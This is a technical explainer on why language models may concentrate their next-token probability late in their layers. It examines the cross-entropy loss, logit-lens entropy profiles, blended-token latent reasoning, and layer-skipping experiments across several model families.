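# Why next-token pretraining may push language models to commit to a single token in their final layers

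## The claim, and the measurements it rests on

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure picks one. The network learns to assign these probabilities through next-token pretraining, in which developers run it over large amounts of text and adjust its weights so that it gives a high probability to each token that came next, given the tokens before it. After its last layer, the finished model often assigns almost all of the probability to one token.

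In April 2026 Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach attributed this to pretraining on natural language, which they argued "biases models to commit to a token in the last layers", where committing means placing nearly all the probability on one token. They reasoned that the objective rewards predicting discrete tokens, so the network learns internal representations that keep tokens apart and maps an input that lies between several tokens onto the nearest one.

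The claim grew out of research on reasoning. Language models solve hard problems better when they first write out intermediate steps, a practice known as chain of thought. But each step keeps one token and discards whatever information the probabilities carried about the others, as Backour (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*. Several groups therefore tried passing continuous vectors from step to step instead of words, hoping that one vector could carry several candidate continuations. This mostly did not work with pretrained models. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* that when a model receives a blend of tokens, its next prediction depends almost entirely on the token with the largest weight.

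Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach compared off-the-shelf models that receive blends, a pretrained model fine-tuned to reason in vectors, and small models trained from scratch to do the task in vectors. Only the models trained from scratch showed signs of holding several candidates at once. The researchers attribute this to both pretraining and capacity. They say next-token pretraining is not the sole factor, because deeper networks tended to find shortcuts even when trained from scratch.

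A shorter version of the work for the ICLR 2026 conference, *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, covered only the first two set-ups and did not yet attribute the collapse to pretraining. It also placed the collapse "within the first few layers" rather than the final ones. Both findings can be true, because a network can stop distinguishing a blend from its main component early on and still reach a sharp prediction only at the end. Much of the difficulty in judging the claim comes from treating these two events as one.

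### How a prediction leaves the network

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because its parts are few and well documented, for instance in *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020). Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The largest version of the model represents each token as a vector of 1,600 numbers, called its embedding, and stores these vectors in one matrix. To process a token, the model first looks up its embedding and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

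The vector then passes through 48 layers. Each layer reads it, computes an update, and adds the update to what was there:

x(i) = x(i−1) + f(i)

Here x(i) is the vector after layer i, and f(i) is that layer's contribution. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Because layers only add to the vector, researchers call the running sum at each token position the residual stream. A layer's contribution can cancel part of that sum, so information from earlier layers may not be preserved.

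After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix W, which turns 1,600 numbers into 50,257 scores, one per token. In GPT-2 this is the embedding matrix again, used in the other direction; many larger models have a separate one. The scores go by the name of logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

where z(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The result is the final distribution.

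Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so commitment is always a matter of degree. The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so scaling up all the logits sharpens the distribution without changing the order of the candidates. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, doubling the logits moves them to about 0.84 and 0.16, and doubling again moves them to about 0.97 and 0.03. A top-ranked token that has stopped changing therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has committed to it.

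### Entropy, and what it counts

The usual measure of how far a distribution spreads is Shannon entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If one token has probability 0.99 and another has the remaining 0.01, the entropy is about 0.06 nats. Two tokens at 0.5 each give 0.69. Entropy is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, so the maximum depends on vocabulary size. It is 10.8 for GPT-2 and 11.9 for the Qwen models that Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach tested, which have 151,643 tokens. Raw values from different model families are therefore not exactly comparable.

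Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of equally likely candidates, which is 2 for the even split and about 1.06 for the 0.99 case. Very unlikely tokens can distort this number somewhat. If the remaining 0.01 is spread over all the other tokens instead of falling on one, the entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.16 nats, even though none of those tokens is a serious candidate.

In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) tested whether entropy tracks the number of candidate tokens. They defined the candidates as the smallest set of tokens that together hold 60% of the probability, and compared changes in their number from one layer to the next with changes in entropy. The rank correlation was between 0.74 and 0.88 in four Llama and Gemma models. That is strong enough to treat falling entropy as a sign of fewer candidates, but not to infer their exact number.

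Entropy also doesn't depend on which tokens share the probability. An even split between an opening bracket and an opening brace has the same entropy, 0.69 nats, as an even split between two rival answers to a question. To tell whether a model keeps alternative lines of reasoning open, we also have to look at the tokens.

### Reading the layers in between

The final distribution shows where the computation ended. To see how it got there, nostalgebraist applied the model's own output step to the vectors in the middle of the network:

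p(i) = softmax(W · norm(x(i)))

where norm is the rescaling that normally precedes the output matrix. This is the logit lens. At the last layer it returns the model's real prediction; at any earlier layer it returns what the model would predict if the remaining layers contributed nothing. There was no guarantee that the results would make sense, since a network could in principle store its intermediate work in a form that the output matrix cannot read. Nostalgebraist suggested that the additive structure discourages this. A layer that adds to a running sum has little reason to switch to a new coordinate system.

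In GPT-2 the intermediate predictions did make sense. Early layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, and later layers moved gradually towards the final answer. In most cases the eventual top token already ranked high by the middle of the network. This is compatible with the claim that the model commits to a token in its last layers, because a token can rank first well before it holds most of the probability. For example, a token could lead from layer 24 onwards with a probability of 0.3 and reach 0.95 only at layer 47.

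Ali and colleagues turned the lens into a compact measurement. For a token at position j in a network of L layers, they compute the entropy of the lens prediction at each layer and collect the values in order:

h(j) = (H(p(1)), H(p(2)), …, H(p(L)))

This sequence is the entropy profile. A profile that stays near 8 nats for most of the depth and falls to 0.1 over the last few layers indicates late commitment, while one that reaches 0.1 halfway and stays there indicates early commitment. The final distribution may be identical in both cases. Sampling only some of the layers makes it harder to locate a fall. When Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach compared blended with ordinary input in Qwen2-1.5B, which has 28 layers, they took readings at layers 0, 7, 14, 21 and 27, so a fall between the last two readings could have happened anywhere in a stretch of six layers.

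The lens has known errors, some of them systematic, and nostalgebraist warned from the start that it recovers only part of what the vectors contain. In one of the original examples, the text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to "say", so "plasma" was the obvious continuation. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but the lens ranked the word low until the very last layers. The network must have kept the information all along in a form the lens did not pick up.

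### Blended tokens, latent reasoning and superposition

Ordinary generation feeds the embedding of one chosen token back into the model. A blended token replaces it with a weighted average of several embeddings:

ẽ = Σ p(v) e(v)

where e(v) is the embedding of token v and the weights p(v) add up to one. Other names in the literature are soft token, concept token and mixture. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, took the weights from the model's own final distribution, and hoped in this way to preserve a "superposition" of reasoning paths without any further training.

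Backour gives an example of such an input, using the words "blood", "grass" and "sky", which each suggest a different colour. Their embeddings are averaged with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the resulting vector is put into a question asking what colour the thing is. If the output mirrored the blend, the model would answer red with probability 0.5, and green and blue with 0.25 each. Averaged over six such triples and ten wordings of the question, the models put 99.5% on red. This result alone does not show that the training objective is responsible. Blended embeddings lie outside anything a model met in training, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so the experimenter has to choose what counts as the right answer.

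Latent reasoning is the wider practice of passing continuous vectors, rather than written tokens, from one reasoning step to the next. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, which feeds the model's last hidden vector straight back in as the next input, skipping the softmax that would turn it into probabilities. This changes how a sharp final distribution could do harm. A blend in the style of Zhang and colleagues takes its weights from that distribution, so if one token has a probability of 0.99, the blend is practically that token. Coconut doesn't use that distribution, so if its vector fails to carry several candidates, the cause has to lie in the hidden vector itself or in what the model learned to do with it.

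Superposition here means that one hidden vector carries several candidate continuations at once. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can work on the task of deciding which of two points in a network of one-way links can be reached from a given start. A two-layer transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, can solve the task in a number of continuous steps equal to the network's diameter, because each vector holds every point on the current frontier of the search. In the best known result for transformers that reason in written tokens with a fixed number of layers, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of points. The architecture therefore allows superposition, and whatever prevents it in pretrained models must come from somewhere else. In older neural network research, such as Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*,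 the word means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A model can do that constantly while carrying only one candidate for the next token.

In the main experiment behind the April 2026 claim, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach drew k tokens at random, blended them with equal weights of 1/k, fed the blend to Qwen2-1.5B and recorded the entropy profile. For every k they tried, entropy fell steeply in the final layers. Because the tokens were weighted equally, an uneven starting blend can't explain the fall. In a copy of the network with random parameters, entropy stayed high throughout.

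However, the entropy is measured on the next-token prediction, not on the blend. Given a blend of ten city names, the model might well predict a comma confidently, because a comma is a good guess after any of them. The entropy would then be low even though the blend still contained all ten names.

### Three claims in one

The claim that language models commit to a single token in their final layers contains at least three assertions, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for the others.

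(a) The final distribution is sharp, and it becomes sharp late. Entropy profiles on ordinary text can settle this descriptive claim if the lens is accurate enough at the relevant layers and the layers are sampled finely enough to define "late".

(b) The training objective causes the sharpness, and causes more of it than the text warrants. Low entropy cannot establish this, because a sharp prediction can be correct, as when a model puts a probability of 0.99 on "Paris" after "The capital of France is". But if half of all writers continue a sentence with "tea" and half with "coffee", the best possible prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a model that puts 0.99 on "tea" is much more confident than its training text supports. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the model's probabilities with actual frequencies and analyzing what the loss function rewards.

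Comparing the trained network with a copy that has random weights helps separate what the network learned from what its architecture does anyway. Backour found in all eight models tested that untrained networks already distort blends somewhat and that training makes the distortion much worse. But an untrained network doesn't show how uncertain a trained one should be, since its output is flat because it has not learned that "Paris" follows. The choice of model also matters. Many models in this literature went through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning after pretraining, which may have contributed to their sharpness. Qwen2-1.5B is a base model, so its sharpness is easier to attribute to pretraining.

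(c) The model has lost its uncertainty internally. This claim matters most for latent reasoning, but it has the least direct support from the entropy measurements. The final distribution is a single readout of a vector with more than a thousand dimensions, and later steps can still use the vectors at earlier layers and positions through attention. A model could put 0.99 on one token while its hidden state still encoded another as a close rival, much as GPT-2 retained "plasma" where the lens could not detect it. Nor is high entropy evidence that a model is keeping alternatives, since the random-weight copy of Qwen2-1.5B had high entropy at every layer but no candidates to keep. Testing for internal uncertainty requires trying to decode the alternatives from the hidden states, then altering those states to see whether the model's later output depends on them.

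## What the next-token loss rewards

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, describe the collapse of blended inputs as "precisely what the training objective rewards". The loss formula shows that the objective does reward certainty on any single training example. Whether it also rewards a model for being more certain than its text warrants depends on how often similar contexts come up in training.

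### One correct token per example

At each position in a training text, exactly one token comes next. The target is therefore a one-hot vector: a list with one entry per vocabulary token, holding a 1 for the token that occurred and a 0 for every other. Cross-entropy between this target and the prediction has only one nonzero term, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes, so the loss at that position is

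L = −log p(g)

where g is the token that came next. If the model gave g a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 nats. At 0.99 it is 0.01, and it reaches zero only at a probability of 1. The one-hot target comes from the data, since cross-entropy also accepts targets that cover several tokens. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026), for example, describes a method that keeps the same loss but has the model predict a bag of upcoming tokens.

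Training adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. To see what this does to the logits, we can insert the softmax formula into the loss:

L = −z(g) + log Σ exp(z(u))

The derivative of the second term with respect to z(v) is exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), which is p(v) again. The first term contributes −1 for the observed token and nothing for the others. Together they give

∂L/∂z(v) = p(v) − y(v)

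where y is the one-hot target. *Efficient Token-Level Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Models via Velocity Alignment* (2026) reaches the same result by a longer route through the chain rule. The gradient on the logits is simply the predicted distribution minus the target.

Suppose a model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6, "coffee" 0.3 and all other tokens 0.1 between them, and the text continues with "coffee". The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is −0.7 for "coffee", 0.6 for "tea" and 0.1 in total for the rest. Gradient descent therefore raises the logit of "coffee" and lowers every other logit, with "tea" falling the most because it had the highest probability. According to the derivation in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), it also pushes the last hidden vector towards the observed token's row in the output matrix and away from the average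 of all rows weighted by the tokens' current probabilities.

*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates this in reinforcement learning terms. Cross-entropy gives the observed token a reward of 1/p and every other token a reward of zero. The other tokens lose probability only because probabilities must sum to one. Under either description, training on a token raises its probability and lowers the others, and a pretraining run does this trillions of times. This doesn't mean that the model must end up with all its probability on one token.

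### What the updates add up to

That conclusion fails when the same context can continue in different ways. If token A follows a context 70% of the time and token B follows it 30% of the time, the updates to A's logit cancel out on average for a model that already predicts 0.7 and 0.3. Whenever A occurs, its logit rises in proportion to 0.3, the distance between 0.7 and 1. Whenever B occurs, A's logit falls in proportion to 0.7. Over ten typical occurrences of the context, the seven rises and the three falls each add up to 2.1.

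If the model predicts 0.99 for A, the seven rises total only 0.07 and the three falls total 2.97, so the updates push A's probability back down. In general, the average gradient is p(v) − q(v), where q(v) is the frequency with which token v follows the context. The gradient is zero when the prediction equals the frequencies.

The average loss leads to the same answer. Adding and subtracting the entropy of q splits it into two parts:

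−Σ q(v) log p(v) = −Σ q(v) log q(v) + Σ q(v) log (q(v)/p(v))

= H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The first part is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the prediction p is from the frequencies q. It is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1, so −KL = Σ q(v) log (p(v)/q(v)) is at most Σ (p(v) − q(v)), which is at most zero. It equals zero only when p and q are identical, so the loss has its unique minimum at the true conditional distribution. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) apply the same identity to whole sequences and conclude that training drives a model towards the distribution of its data, as far as its capacity allows.

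For the 70/30 context, the numbers are as follows, all in nats except the first column.

| Probability given to A | Entropy of the prediction | Average loss | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.39 | 0.78 |

Predicting the true 70/30 split gives an average loss of 0.61 nats, and predicting 99/1 gives more than twice that. Almost all of the 99/1 loss comes from the 30% of cases in which B follows, where the loss is 4.6 nats each time. An underconfident 50/50 prediction has an average loss only 0.08 nats higher than the 70/30 prediction.

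However, the loss is fairly flat near its minimum. Raising the predicted probability from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the prediction's entropy from 0.61 to 0.50 nats but raises the loss by only 0.03 nats. This may help explain a result from Wu and colleagues, who altered the reward for the observed token in models of 1 to 20 billion parameters. Amplifying the reward clearly lowered entropy and damping it raised entropy, but perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) settled at similar low values. A good test loss is therefore weak evidence that a model is exactly as uncertain as it should be, though it does rule out a model that predicts something like 99/1 in a large share of 70/30 contexts.

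No real network matches q everywhere, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a reason to expect rough calibration. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all outputs that a model rates above some threshold by a common factor s, then rescale so that all probabilities sum to one. The slope of the loss at s = 1 is the total probability the model gives this group minus the group's true probability. If the model gives 0.9 to a group whose true probability is 0.7, the slope is 0.2, and a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. Training that stops there has not reached a minimum, provided the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment. This condition is weak, since it concerns a single threshold and even a uniform prediction satisfies it. But it counts against systematic overconfidence, and researchers often find that base models are well calibrated.

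### Contexts that occur only once

All of this assumes that q describes how often each token follows the context. Training uses only the frequencies in the training text, and for long contexts these can be very different from how often writers in general would choose each token.

Suppose the 70/30 context occurs only once in the corpus and A happens to follow. A's recorded frequency is then 100%, so the training loss at this position is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 1. The argument for sharp outputs is correct in this case, because a model that fits its training text perfectly will commit to A even though three in ten writers would have chosen B.

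Most contexts in long documents are of this kind. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexed 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and looked up passages from documents kept out of the index. For each token, it found the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also appeared in the index. The median length was six tokens. A modern model predicts each token from hundreds or thousands of preceding ones, so almost every full context in its training data is unique.

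For more than half of the tokens, even the matching runs had just one recorded continuation, and it was correct 75% of the time. A corpus can therefore look much more deterministic than the language it samples. A predictor with only these counts would do best to give the recorded token a probability of about 0.75. Giving it 0.99 would increase the loss on new text by roughly 0.6 nats per token, however the remaining probability is divided.

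Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, calls it "essentially improbable" that every context has only one continuation. For example, "She is excellent at her role as a" might be followed by "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother". This is plainly right for short contexts, but the counts by Liu and colleagues suggest that after a handful of tokens, the context at most positions has only one continuation in the data, unless we treat similar contexts as the same.

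### What gradient descent does with unseen tokens

A large network may be able to fit its training text in many ways, and the loss alone does not determine which one it will find. An optimiser still tends to arrive at one kind of solution, and this tendency is called implicit bias. Thrampoulidis proved what this bias is for a simplified model that consists only of the last step of a language model. In this model, each distinct context has a fixed vector, and training adjusts only the output matrix W, which turns these vectors into logits.

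To reach the lowest possible loss, W has to get two kinds of logit differences right. For two tokens a and b that both followed a context in training, the difference must equal their log-odds:

z(a) − z(b) = log (q(a)/q(b))

In the 70/30 case, the logits of A and B should differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which is a finite gap. But tokens that never followed the context should have a probability of zero, and softmax cannot produce zero from finite logits. The loss can only approach its lower bound as the gap between the logits of seen and unseen tokens grows without limit.

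The theorem says that gradient descent does both. If the data permit both conditions, then after a large number of steps k the matrix is approximately

W(k) ≈ W* + R(k) M

where W* is a fixed matrix that produces the correct log-odds among the seen tokens. M is a fixed direction that separates seen from unseen tokens by the widest possible margin, and R(k) is a number that grows to infinity. M gives all the tokens seen after a context the same logit, so adding more and more of it leaves the odds among them unchanged.

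For the 70/30 context, the model ends up with a probability of 0.7 on A, 0.3 on B and almost nothing on other tokens. Its entropy falls to 0.61 nats and stays there, even as the weights keep growing. For a context with only one continuation in the training data, the same process takes the entropy to zero. Growing logit gaps may therefore reflect only the near-zero probability of tokens that never followed the context in training, so they are not enough to show that the model has committed to one token.

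The growth is also slow. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, solved the training dynamics for a single context with k equally likely continuations. Late in training, the probability left on impossible tokens is roughly proportional to k/t, where t is training time. Training for ten times as long therefore reduces that probability to about a tenth. For the same training time, it is about ten times as high in a context with ten possible continuations as in a context with one.

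Thrampoulidis's result depends on strong assumptions: the context vectors never change, the optimiser is plain gradient descent with small steps, and the number of steps tends to infinity. Thrampoulidis proves that the two conditions can hold if the vectors have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts, but the largest GPT-2 has 1,600 dimensions and trained on billions of tokens. Having that many dimensions is sufficient but not necessary, and Thrampoulidis points out that a nonlinear network could make up for a smaller vector with extra width or depth.

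Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, relaxed one of the assumptions by letting training adjust the context vectors too. They again found the correct log-odds among seen tokens, in the limit where the penalty on large weights vanishes. Their theorem applies only when the vectors are at least as long as the vocabulary, a condition GPT-2 does not meet either. But shorter vectors do not force a model to commit to a single token. Zucchet and colleagues show that with ideal context vectors, 2k dimensions are enough to represent any set of k equally likely continuations, so 1,600 dimensions would be enough for 800. Real networks need somewhat more dimensions because their vectors are not ideal, but 1,600 is easily enough to represent a choice between two tokens.

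### One pass through the text, and shared weights

The theorem describes a model trained on the same text forever. In pretraining, developers usually train the model on most of the text only once or a few times. A context that occurs only once in training produces a single update in A's favour, so nothing keeps pushing A's probability towards 1. In a single pass, each stretch of text is also a fresh sample, so the average update lowers the loss on text in general rather than on a fixed set of documents.

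Zucchet and colleagues isolated the effect of sampling by comparing training on one sampled token at a time with training on the full distribution. For small learning rates, sampling scatters the logits around their average path but leaves that path unchanged. A model might therefore favour one of two equally likely tokens by chance, but its predictions show no general drift towards one-hot. The scatter also adds a permanent error to the loss, which is zero when only one continuation is possible and grows with the number of possible continuations.

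Contexts also share weights. Thousands of stories may include a scene in which a host offers a guest something to drink, each worded differently and occurring only once. If the network maps these contexts to nearly the same vector, their updates combine as if one context had occurred thousands of times. If 70% of the stories continue with "tea", the updates again balance when the model gives "tea" a probability of about 0.7. To commit to a single token in every story, the network would have to distinguish the stories and memorise each one. This is more likely when the network is large and the developers repeat the same text many times, and the training loss can then produce excess certainty.

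The same researchers tested this on data with known probabilities. They recorded how often each word followed each pair of words in a collection of simple stories, then generated 100 million tokens from those frequencies. A four-layer transformer trained on these tokens made larger errors on ambiguous contexts, as the theory predicts. But it erred by leaving probability on words that never followed, so its predictions had more entropy than the true distributions. Training on the full distribution instead of sampled words helped considerably where many words were possible and made almost no difference where only one was. One-hot targets therefore did harm, even though the model ended up too uncertain rather than overconfident. Word pairs recur often, so the test does not cover unique contexts, where the case for overconfidence is strongest.

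For real text they had no true distribution to compare with, so they used the 13-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo-2 instead. To estimate how often similar contexts had occurred, they counted neighbouring vectors in a sample of 100,000 text sequences. Among contexts of similar frequency, the 1-billion-parameter version again disagreed more with the larger one where the next token was more ambiguous. The two models agreed closely on some rare contexts, however, because the answer could be copied from earlier text. The measure gives the size of the disagreement but not its direction, and the larger model also makes errors, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the small model was too sharp.

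Errors can also build up when a model continues from its own output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) cites earlier findings that entropy per step rises as generated text gets longer, which is again the opposite of committing to a single token.

### Why sharpening might come late

The next-token loss depends only on the model's final distribution. The logit lens can turn the vector at any layer into a prediction, but ordinary training never computes those intermediate predictions. Two networks with identical final distributions therefore have the same loss, even if one gives its top token a probability of 0.95 halfway through and the other does so only in its last layer.

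This shows that late sharpening is possible, but not that it will happen. Earlier layers also learn from the loss, because gradients travel back to them from the last layer (*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, 2025). Because layers only add to the residual stream, the derivative of the loss with respect to x(i) is the derivative with respect to the final vector x(L), plus terms that pass through the later layers. Every layer therefore receives a copy of the push towards the observed token's row in the output matrix, along with those other terms. On its own, this copy would favour early layers that already point towards the observed token.

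Attention at later positions reads the vectors in the middle of the network, so these vectors may need to hold information about the sentence that has no bearing on the very next token. The vector after the last layer goes only to the output step, so a network could concentrate it on a single token without depriving later positions of information. This makes late sharpening plausible, but only measurement can show in which layer it starts and how steep it is.

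The loss also doesn't measure how a model handles blended tokens, since they never occur in ordinary pretraining. If pretraining does make blends collapse, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argue, the collapse comes from how trained networks respond to unfamiliar inputs and does not follow from the formula for the loss.

### Text that leaves little choice

Even a perfectly calibrated model would put nearly all its probability on one token at many positions, because much of written language is predictable from the preceding words. Tokenisation adds to this predictability by splitting long words such as "hippopotamus" into several tokens. After the first few, there is only one sensible way to finish the word.

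The exact-match method of Liu and colleagues did well on such words, on common phrases such as "born in", and on the later parts of names. Using only counts, it gave more than half of its probability to the correct next token in 47% of cases. That share was 29% when the researchers limited the context to the four preceding tokens, and above 75% when the matching run was at least 15 tokens long. A neural network can also use grammar, meaning and distant parts of the document, which exact matching cannot, so it should be able to give one token a high probability even more often.

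Reasoning text appears to follow the same pattern. In their study of modified losses, Wu and colleagues cite several findings that most tokens in a chain of thought have low entropy, with uncertainty concentrated in a few "forking" tokens where the reasoning can take different directions. Those entropies come from models, so they cannot independently confirm that the text is predictable, but they are consistent with the corpus counts. An accurate model should have low average entropy over a whole passage. Excess certainty would have to show up at the forks, where a model can misjudge how evenly matched the alternatives are with little effect on the average.

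## Entropy measured layer by layer in trained models

The loss function does not determine the layer in which a model sharpens its prediction, so this has to be measured. Ali and colleagues computed entropy profiles for 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. They started each model from a blank prompt and averaged the profiles of the 32 tokens it generated. Model-generated text differs from human writing, but this method tests all the models under the same conditions.

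### Profiles by model family

The profiles had no common shape. In GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell again near the end. The Llama profile fits a model that commits in its last layers, while the GPT profile looks more like steady narrowing. All 12 models went through next-token pretraining, so the objective alone cannot explain the difference. Ali and colleagues do not know which parts of the architecture or training produce a given profile.

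Within a family, the entropy profiles of small and large models matched when the researchers measured depth as a fraction of total layers. For example, a fall in entropy that begins three quarters of the way through would start around layer 12 in a 16-layer model and layer 24 in a 32-layer one. The match was not perfect, since a simple classifier could sort the profiles into four size classes almost as reliably as into families.

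Entropy rose and fell with the number of candidate tokens, and neighbouring layers shared many of their candidates. A fall in entropy therefore usually means that some candidates drop out, not that a new set replaces the old one.

Averaging over tokens can hide how suddenly entropy falls. Suppose each token's entropy drops from 8 nats to 0 within a single layer, but that layer varies from 10 to 30 across tokens. The average would then fall gradually between layers 10 and 30, even though no single token's entropy did. The gradual GPT profiles could in principle arise this way.

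Ali and colleagues also tried the method on image classifiers, which assign probabilities to image categories instead of tokens. Entropy again started high and fell mostly in the final layers, though in the largest network, with about 300 million parameters, the fall began earlier and was smoother. A late drop is therefore not unique to language or next-token prediction. But these classifiers, like language models, learn from examples with one correct label each, so the comparison does not show whether one-hot targets contribute to the drop.

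### Skipping the layers where entropy changes most

Ali and colleagues tested whether these changes matter for accuracy by running six Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they ranked the layers by how much entropy rose or fell from the previous layer. They then skipped 10% to 50% of the layers by setting their contributions to zero, starting with the layers where entropy rose most or those where it fell most. As a baseline, they skipped layers at random.

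In most of the models, removing the layers where entropy rose most hurt performance more than removing those where it fell most. In the Llama models, skipping only the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. The opposite pattern held for Gemma-2-2B-it, an instruction-tuned model.

An unchanged score wouldn't show that late sharpening is unimportant, because the researchers took the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's answer. Removing a layer that only increases the leading letter's margin wouldn't change which letter leads, however much that layer sharpened the distribution.

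The Llama result may also have a simpler explanation. Entropy in these models starts low and then climbs, so the largest rise probably comes early. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers one at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models. Deleting the first layer ruined performance, while deleting most of the middle layers made little difference. If the largest rise in Llama is in one of the first layers, skipping that layer could ruin the model for reasons unrelated to entropy. The baseline doesn't rule this out, because a random choice of layers would usually miss that one.

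### Entropy sometimes rises at the end

Lad and colleagues also measured entropy with the logit lens, on a million tokens from the Pile. In Pythia models, entropy sometimes rose in the final layers. They suggest that these layers reduce confidence in predictions that had become overconfident, and they link this to a class of neurons described in the next section.

As entropy rose over these layers, the KL divergence between the lens prediction and the final distribution kept shrinking, in some cases faster than before, so the models were still moving toward their final answer. This happens when a layer near the end is more confident than the final distribution. If the lens gives two tokens probabilities of 95% and 5%, and the final distribution gives them 70% and 30%, the remaining layers have to raise entropy from 0.20 to 0.61 nats to match it.

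So a late drop in entropy is not universal. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report one in every pretrained model they examined, but those models all came from the Qwen, GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Their finding holds for several widely used models, but it does not establish that next-token pretraining always produces a late drop, since Pythia went through the same kind of pretraining and does not show one.

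One possible reason for the difference is that models can reach nearly the same predictions even when their probabilities change very differently across layers. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared three small models using about 3,000 incomplete sentences, such as "Hearing noises from above, the confused man inspected the", and the words that people had used to complete them. They used the logit lens to follow the probabilities of those words through the layers. In GPT-2 the probabilities changed sharply between the second-to-last layer and the last, while in Pythia-160M they rose gradually. Yet the final probabilities of the two models were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92.

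RoBERTa, the third model, also changed sharply at the last layer, although it is trained to fill in masked words anywhere in a sentence. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix for input embeddings and output, while Pythia uses two separate matrices. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think this affects how the models change from layer to layer. This is still a guess, because they compared only three models, which also differ in their training data.

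The sharp change in GPT-2 does not necessarily contradict the gradual GPT profiles of Ali and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Entropy falls when probability concentrates on a few tokens, whichever they are. According to Buxó-Lugo and colleagues, the layers before GPT-2's last one favour very frequent words such as "the" and "an". Probability could gradually concentrate on such words and then move to the words that people chose.

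### When the top-ranked token settles

Some researchers track the top-ranked token instead of entropy. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (November 2026) defines the settling layer as the earliest layer from which the top-ranked token stays the same through the final layer. Hu ran six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters on nine prompts, and the models always picked the most probable token.

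In five of the six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share was highest in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, at 85%, where the median token settled 87% of the way through the layers. It was lowest in Llama-3.1-8B, at 33%. If settling were equally likely at every depth, the share would be 25%.

Llama-3.1-8B was also the only model in the group without post-training, so its early settling might suggest that late settling comes more from post-training than from pretraining. The early settling could also reflect repetitive text, because the model repeated itself heavily and repeated text is easy to predict. In one run of 2,048 tokens, it used only 45 different tokens and ended up in a short loop.

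The layer at which a word becomes the model's top prediction also depends on the type of word. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) examined four base models, using beginnings of passages from English Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, both with 32 layers, words like "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached it around layer 20. The layer at which words last reached the top rank followed a similar pattern. Within names of several tokens, the first token took longest. When the answer to a factual question was three tokens long, as in "New York City", the first, second and third tokens emerged in Pythia-6.9B around layers 27, 20 and 12.

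In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third at the output. The final layer replaced almost 80% of these early top-ranked tokens. Gupta and colleagues explain that a layer with little information about the context predicts best by ranking common tokens first. If its probabilities were well calibrated, such a layer would also have high entropy, because the ten most common tokens make up only about a quarter of the text.

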